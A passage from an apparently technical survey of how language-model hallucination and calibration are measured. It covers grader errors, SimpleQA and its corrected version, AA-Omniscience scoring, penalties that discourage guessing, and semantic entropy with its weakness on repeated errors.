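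The same mistake could have distorted the study's measure of self-monitoring, which was whether the models hedged with words such as "I think" or "might". A reply like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" sounds uncertain, so labeling it as a wrong answer would probably have made hedging look like a better sign of error than it was, much as ROUGE-L did with length. With the corrected labels, hedging barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56).

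Agreement can also hide an effect of length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, demonstrates this with simulated data in which the language-model raters are built to favor longer texts. Length correlated with score at 0.38 for the human raters and 0.56 for the language models. Five standard checks of consistency failed to detect the bias. It appeared only when the gap between model and human scores was compared with the length of the text. The size of the effect was chosen for the simulation, so it is not evidence of how biased real graders are.

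### What a grading check should report

A single figure for a grader's accuracy is not enough if the study compares models, prompts or confidence scores. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and a grader rejects 30% of one model's right answers and 10% of the other's. Their measured accuracies will be 42% and 54%, a difference that exists only in the grading. In general, for a model with true accuracy a:

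error in measured accuracy = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers accepted − a × share of right answers rejected

Even a grader with the same two error rates for every model will distort a comparison if the models differ in accuracy.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows this happening in a study of social pressure. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up messages that pressed them in different ways. An automatic grader recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 was high, at 0.916 across 288 responses, but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per kind of prompt, chance could account for much of this spread.

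A comparison on matched cases gave firmer evidence that the conclusion depends on the grader. According to the automatic grader, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. When another language model labeled the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference was only 2.3 points, small enough to be chance. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both graders. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show which grader is right.

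Crayton's protocol, together with the cases above, suggests that a sound check should report:

- how the researchers chose the answers to check, since a sample of hard cases is good for finding faults but misstates the overall error rate (the same grader's F1 was 0.669 on a sample weighted toward hard cases)
- how many right answers the grader rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted, separately for each model or condition in the comparison
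- whether the grading errors are related to the confidence scores, or to something that affects both, such as length
- who gave the reference verdicts, whether they could see the grader's labels, how often they agreed, and whether they used each label as the rules define it
- whether the study's main result holds when calculated from the reference verdicts on the same answers.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of self-monitoring, publishes several of these details. One of its authors checked 420 items without seeing the automatic labels and disagreed with 42 of them. Thirty-five of the disagreements came from a single experiment, and the paper traces them all to parsing errors. Five people also independently labeled another set of 600 items, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them.

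Such checks need more answers than researchers often label. Crayton estimates that about 20 responses per condition, all free of unsupported claims, would be enough to detect a difference in false alarm rates as large as that between 2.6% and 33.3%. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 292 per condition.

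## Short factual questions and credit for declining to answer

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with graders by asking only questions that have one short, undisputed answer. OpenAI did this in 2024 with SimpleQA, the 4,326 questions that Chhikara later asked with and without answer options. The model still has to produce the answer itself, but the grader only has to compare a name, date or number with a reference. SimpleQA also counts "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, so researchers can give a model a better score for declining a question it would have got wrong.

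### How OpenAI wrote and checked the questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe the rules that human annotators followed when writing questions. Each question had to specify the kind of answer required. Annotators couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. The answer had to stay the same over time, and a web page had to support it. Four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, then answered the question, and the annotator kept it only if at least one of them got it wrong.

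A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first one's answer. The team dropped the question if the two disagreed or if their sources all came from one website. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the reference 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the grading program, 13 were mistakes by the third annotator, and 28 were caused by faults in the questions. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers. The team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

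A ChatGPT model gives each response one of three grades:

- *Correct* means that the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect* means that something in the response contradicts the reference, even if the model hedged.
- *Not attempted* means that the response neither gives the whole reference answer nor contradicts it.

One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is graded as correct, "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded as incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two grades.

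To get a single number, they used the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted questions:

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score has a loophole, because a model that is more than 50% sure of an answer always gains by giving it. Guessing often helps at lower confidence too. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

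### Stated percentages and repeated answers

Wei and colleagues used the questions to test calibration in two ways. In the first, the model gave its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, and they compared the percentages with accuracy. In the second, the model answered each question 100 times, and they compared the frequency of its most common answer with how often that answer was right.

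The 2024 models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was well below the percentages they gave. When a model was asked the same question repeatedly, the answers it gave more often were also more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. This test grouped answers by exact wording, so "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia" would count as different answers and make the model look less consistent than it was.

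The way OpenAI chose the questions also probably makes models look more overconfident on SimpleQA than they would on ordinary questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. If researchers keep only the 200 questions it got wrong and test it again, it will look overconfident by about 80 percentage points. SimpleQA's filter was much milder, since one wrong answer out of four was enough to keep a question, and it affects other models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

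Good results on short answers may not carry over to long ones, a question Wei and colleagues left open. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts alone and as part of a longer request, and found systematic disagreement between the short and long answers. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

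### The corrected version

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that many of the original SimpleQA questions were near-duplicates. For instance, 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing repetition, balancing topics and answer types, and leaving out questions that relied on websites whose owners restrict AI companies' use of them.

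Haas and colleagues also checked the reference answers. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. This is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Haas and colleagues had earlier favored keeping questions that three leading models all got wrong. Selecting this way raises the share of faulty questions, since even a model that knows the fact will be marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

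To find weaknesses in the grader, the team had it grade each response ten times and read the responses whose grades varied most. One weakness was its handling of approximate numbers. When a model was asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, it answered 8,333, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference was 8,282. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. The new grading rules also treat a list of guesses as not attempted if the model doesn't commit to one, whereas OpenAI's rules had counted such a list as incorrect.

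The results for three of the models tested show how much the F-score favors guessing. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9% | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | +2.9 |

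GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Claude's fewer wrong answers don't prove that it was good at recognizing its errors, because it was right on only 54% of the questions it attempted, and nobody knows how it would have done on the questions it declined to answer.

Models with web search answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model remembers. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) is a similar test in Chinese, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar set of questions that reflect users' interests and have answers in Wikipedia.

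### Results in autumn 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a penalty for wrong answers into the main score. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their 6,000 questions cover subjects from law to software and have short, exact answers. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The score runs from −100 to 100:

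score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Declined and partly correct answers count as zero. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8. GPT-5 got more questions right than Claude (39% against 36%), but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, rather than declining or giving a partly correct answer. Jackson and colleagues call this percentage the hallucination rate.

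Scores rose quickly, and the best score on the original questions during 2026 was 44, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results. In October, Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures means that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

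Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Their overall scores were no higher than 64, so their accuracy was at most about 66%. These models apparently decline far more often than Claude on questions they can't answer correctly. But a low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

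Claude's scores also depend on a fallback. In another company's tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a different Claude model answered when Fable 5 refused a question because of its safety policies. Without a fallback, such refusals could count as declined answers, even though they have nothing to do with whether the model knows the answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, takes a different approach and asks models to state their confidence. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also gives a calibration error. This is similar to ECE but squares each gap, so large gaps count for more:

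RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

When the exam first appeared, the models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the most accurate entry had reached 25%, with a calibration error of 50 points. Two entries close behind it had similar accuracies, 21.6% and 20.3%, but calibration errors of 72 and 34 points, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

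Claude Fable 5 has since scored 53%. Higher accuracy alone should have reduced calibration errors substantially, since a model that always reports 90% confidence has an error of 82 points at 8% accuracy and 37 points at 53%. The choice of questions also inflated the early errors, because experts considered only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

### Why models give wrong answers instead of declining

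Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning to imitate text makes some errors hard to avoid, and that most tests then reward models for guessing.

The mathematical part concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Kalai and colleagues relate its errors to a sorting task. Half of the statements to be sorted are valid ones from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all plausible false statements. The base model's own probabilities do the sorting. If there are E plausible false statements, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is:

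rate of wrong generated answers ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the cutoff and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof considers the two kinds of sorting error separately. Suppose a share s of the false statements pass as valid. There are s × E of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model must generate them with a total probability of at least s. Next, suppose a share r of the training text consists of valid statements that fail to pass. Then at least r − δ of the model's output must lie below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this output, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false. Adding the two amounts shows that the model generates false statements with a probability of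 at least s + r − V/E − δ. The sum s + r is twice the sorting error rate, because each kind of statement makes up half of the task.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, V/E, is about 0.005. If the sorting error rate were 20% and δ were 0.01, at least 38% of the model's answers would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

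The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, though errors in the text would probably lead the model to make more. It is only informative if false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make δ larger. Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors are not inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else.

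The inequality doesn't show how well models can review their own text. The sorting uses the probability of a statement's wording, whereas a reviewing model judges a finished answer. The two methods can perform very differently. In the study by Ren and colleagues, asking PaLM 2 about its answers worked much better than using their probabilities. The sorting task also uses random false statements, whereas a model's own errors are ones it assigned enough probability to generate. Finally, the inequality gives only a minimum error rate, so a model that sorts perfectly could still generate many wrong answers.

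### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model can never gain by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is:

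q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model with 90% confidence in its answer would score an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points by answering. At 60% confidence, the average would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, although its prompt doesn't state a threshold.

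One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, and the choice can determine which model scores highest. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer (t = 0.9), Claude Fable 5.2's answers on AA-Omniscience would score about −29. A Gemini 4 model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. Kalai and colleagues reply that the instructions should therefore state the threshold. A model could then adjust how often it declines to answer, and one with good self-monitoring could do best at every threshold. They leave open whether current models can adjust in this way, and the patterns Dai and Wang found in stated percentages are a reason to doubt it.

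The three grades are also crude. They don't distinguish small errors from large ones, and partly right answers and requests for clarification don't fit naturally into any of them. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that grading with three categories is better than grading with only right and wrong.

The score also mixes knowledge with self-monitoring. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong scores 60. So does a model that gets 60 right and declines the other 40. Evaluations therefore have to report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers alongside the score.

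The claim that existing tests cause models to keep guessing is plausible but has less support than the mathematics. It rests on an argument about incentives and the survey of ten benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the grading and observed the effect on training. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate suggests that developers can teach models to decline to answer even while most tests give no credit for it.

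Some influential rankings now give credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's general index, and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a strong model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, and it earns 10.04 index points. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, and it earns only 10.00. Kalai and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because a right answer always adds a point.

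### Bets, tools and withdrawn answers

Declining to answer is one of several behaviors that can reveal a model's confidence without requiring it to state a number. *MIRROR* used five such signals with 16 models and 5,000 questions. The signals were betting points on an answer, declining to answer, choosing the easier of two questions, hedging in ordinary replies, and handing the question to a calculator, a search engine or a human reviewer.

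The betting results are hard to interpret. Models bet between 1 and 10 points, winning that amount if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. With a chance q of being right, a bet of w points earns w(2q − 1) on average. The best bet is therefore 10 points when q is above one half and 1 point when it is below, so a model maximizing its average score would have no reason to bet anything in between. The paper also reports an average "gap" of 0.170, which is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy with and without betting. It describes this gap as overconfidence, but the gap can't be negative and doesn't involve confidence. All 16 models were more accurate when they bet.

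Tasks that combined two subjects give better evidence of overconfidence. Every model's average stated confidence on these tasks was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of them right.

In the main experiment, the models received 597 practical tasks with parts from different subjects. A subject counted as weak for a model if the model's earlier accuracy in that subject was below its own median. The outcome was the share of weak-subject parts that the model handled alone and got wrong.

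| Condition | Failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 60.0% |
| Model sees its earlier scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and gets instructions on using them | 51.4% |
| A program hands weak subjects to someone else | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores didn't help, and instructions helped only somewhat. The paper concludes that models fail to use the information they have about themselves. The large drop in the last row is partly due to how the measure is defined, because a part that the program takes away from the model can't count as the model's failure. Nearly 39% of these transfers were unnecessary. When the helper was right only about half the time, the program raised the overall success rate by less, from 37.3% to 47.5%.

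Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let models take back answers they had already given. Twenty models completed 524 items on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After most answers, they had to say whether they wanted to keep or withdraw the answer. The main measure is:

withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

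Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a difference of 39.4 percentage points, and seven other models scored above 15 points. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on the four tasks scored by accuracy.

Accuracy and withdrawal difference were almost unrelated across models (correlation 0.16), although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. Cacioli cites a reversed ranking of four small models as support, but later withdrew that ranking after repairing the grading program. The items are also closed-answer questions, so the results don't show how models would treat answers they had written without options.

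Cacioli acknowledges that the choice to keep or withdraw may reflect response style as much as self-monitoring. Suppose a model discriminates perfectly, with 90% confidence in each right answer and 60% in each wrong one. The withdrawal difference is 100 points if the model withdraws every answer below 75%, but zero if it withdraws only those below 50%. DeepSeek-R1's behavior could likewise come from a response style with a very strict cutoff. Offering the same choice under several stated penalties for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests in general, would help to separate style from self-monitoring. As the penalty rose, a model that could recognize its errors would withdraw its wrong answers before its right ones.

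## Counting meanings instead of wordings

OpenAI's test of repeated answers on SimpleQA compared exact wordings, which can make a model look less certain than it is, especially when answers are whole sentences. Kuhn and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2023 called semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

### How semantic entropy works

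The calculation has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one.
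4. The program computes the entropy of these totals, where pₖ is the total for group k:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more meanings. The comparison in step 2 has to include the question, because "Canberra" on its own is not a statement, so it can't entail "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

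When a model's token probabilities aren't available, a discrete version of the method counts answers instead, so a group with seven of ten answers gets a probability of 0.7. Suppose a model gives the following ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Wording | Number of answers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
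| "Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The three groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives:

semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

entropy over wordings = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.61

The second figure is twice as high because it includes uncertainty about wording, such as the choice between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". If all six wordings named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy over wordings would still be 1.61. If they named six different cities, both would be 1.61. So entropy over wordings can't distinguish a model that phrases one answer in six ways from a model that is guessing.

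The share of the largest group, 0.7 in this example, is the ordinary agreement score. Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. It would be 0.61 if the other three answers all named Sydney, and 0.94 if they named three different cities. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so researchers usually judge it by AUROC. They can also test the share of the largest group for calibration.

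### Results from 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues first tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA with the largest OPT model. The model's ten answers to a question fell into 3.9 groups on average when it got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the test to answers of a full sentence. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and 400 questions from each of five sets:

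- TriviaQA
- SQuAD, general-knowledge questions written from Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, questions about the life sciences
- NQ-Open, questions that people typed into Google
- SVAMP, elementary-school word problems in mathematics.

The models answered without seeing supporting passages, because seeing them would have left too few errors to study. Each model gave ten varied answers to each question, which GPT-3.5 grouped by meaning for the entropy calculation. It also gave one answer with very little randomness, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. The table shows the average over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

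| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. Semantic entropy needs no graded examples, whereas the classifier got worse on question sets it had not been trained on. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy might be smaller for stronger models.

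Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, though, whichever answer the model finally gives, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Part of its success may come from detecting hard questions, as with the score that Xia and colleagues simulated.

### Fresh questions about a biography

A paragraph contains many facts, so two versions of it will rarely mean the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much either, because the model may write about a person's family the first time and their job the next. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by turning each claim into questions. For example, a biography's claim about someone's birthplace might become "Where was this person born?"

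The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A model split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them to be false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they set that question's entropy to its maximum.

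This average predicted false claims better than either asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). P(True) did slightly better only after the 20% most suspicious claims had been set aside. The researchers found that poorly targeted questions caused most of the method's mistakes. With only 21 people and one model, the experiment shows that the approach can work but provides little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

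### Tests with newer models

These models are all obsolete now, but the 2024 figure has held up in some later tests on small models. The AUROCs that *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports for the same five question sets average 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for P(True).

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) is more critical. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. When the prompt included worked examples, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. The average length of the sampled answers did almost as well, at 0.721 and 0.713, because wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama, the average token probability of a single answer scored slightly higher than semantic entropy, at 0.784. Semantic entropy was still the most consistent of the established methods when the researchers changed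 the grader or the prompt.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four methods on two compressed models small enough for a phone or laptop. Semantic entropy ranked last on one (0.691) and first on the other (0.892). This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the grading program marked the models right on only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions. Accuracy that low on trivia also suggests the program may have rejected some right answers.

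Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of much larger models in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They took 50 answers per question from five commercial models, had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence score. The table shows their results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, agreement |
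|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.181 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.606 | 0.365 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.522 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated percentages for four of the five models. Stated percentages may look less well calibrated than they are, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident. Agreement was still far from calibrated. Claude's largest group contained 83.5% of its answers on average, but was right only 48% of the time.

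A small part of this overconfidence comes from using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up 69% of four samples, on average. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the answer from 25 samples and measuring its share in the other 25. This lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but never by more than 0.02. The rest comes from models repeating wrong answers.

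### Errors that every sample repeats

The main objection to semantic entropy is that it misses errors a model repeats. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten answers, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten named Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude errors learned from training text, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward.

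How much this matters depends on how many errors a model repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations, which vary between samples, must make up a large share of errors, since semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect every kind. This was plausible for the models of the time, but the share may change as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question from nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that appeared in every sample.

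Semantic entropy separated varying errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four of the tested models, but the range for repeated errors was 0.36 to 0.54. Most of this drop follows from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of zero and no right answer can score lower. It is more informative that other methods also did worse on repeated errors. P(True), which doesn't assume that consistent answers are right, ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 on repeated ones.

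The same weakness appears on questions that invite popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some question sets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all five samples agreed.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more repetitive but also rarer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, on five sets of mathematics and science problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the model's sampled answers were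 right, from 37% to 14% on average.

Combining semantic entropy with token probability is one proposed remedy, but it can't be relied on. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model might repeat a wrong answer while giving its words a low probability. In the Qwen3 experiment, however, a high answer probability predicted right answers with reasoning off and wrong answers with reasoning on.

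Using a second model is more promising. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's hidden states and combined it with one trained on the first model's. This raised AUROC on repeated errors in all 16 comparisons, by up to 0.10. However, unlike semantic entropy, this method requires graded training examples.

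### Grouping mistakes and the cost of sampling

Semantic entropy also depends on the model that groups the answers. The entropy is too high if that model separates answers that agree, and too low if it merges answers that conflict. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found that their grouping model was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from another question set.

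It isn't always clear whether two answers should count as the same. Llama 2 sometimes said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in "1998" and sometimes on "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method treated them as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. It would also separate "Canberra" from "Canberra, which took over from Melbourne in 1927". For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues accepted entailment in one direction, as long as neither answer contradicted the other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* groups answers by numerical representations of their meaning instead of using an entailment model.

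The other practical objection is the amount of computing required. Ten answers take about ten times as much as one, and comparing every pair would mean 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues reply that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, that the grouping model can be small, and that each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples, and other researchers have trained classifiers to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. Long text still takes a lot of computing. The 150 biographical claims required 2,700 extra answers, or about 129 per biography.

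### Agreement in long scientific answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated about the meanings of their short answers, even though their training only rewards predicting tokens. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement stays calibrated when models write long explanations. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science.

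The researchers wanted labels that didn't depend on a grader's judgment, so they used only multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. For multiple choice, the model saw one option at a time and reasoned in writing about whether it was correct. The model responded to each prompt ten times, and a follow-up prompt reduced each response to a yes or no, or to a number for arithmetic. The confidence in an answer was the share of the ten responses that gave it.

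The researchers first looked at token probabilities when a model only had to choose a letter. Training to follow instructions often pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, so confidence barely varied across questions. Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely avoided it. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no way to test it.

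They then compared four scores for whole responses, leaving out base models, which couldn't handle the task.

| Score | Result on long responses |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | Close to 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was right |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Close to 0 for almost everything |
| Agreement on the final answer | Rose with accuracy across models and question sets |

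Claim-conditioned probability scores each token by whether its likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the scores. The product shrinks toward zero as the response gets longer. For example, a thousand tokens that each score 0.99 have a product of about 0.00004.

Müller and colleagues conclude that only agreement is well calibrated. One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, can't establish this, because a score that was always 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with accuracy. Their calibration plots are better evidence.

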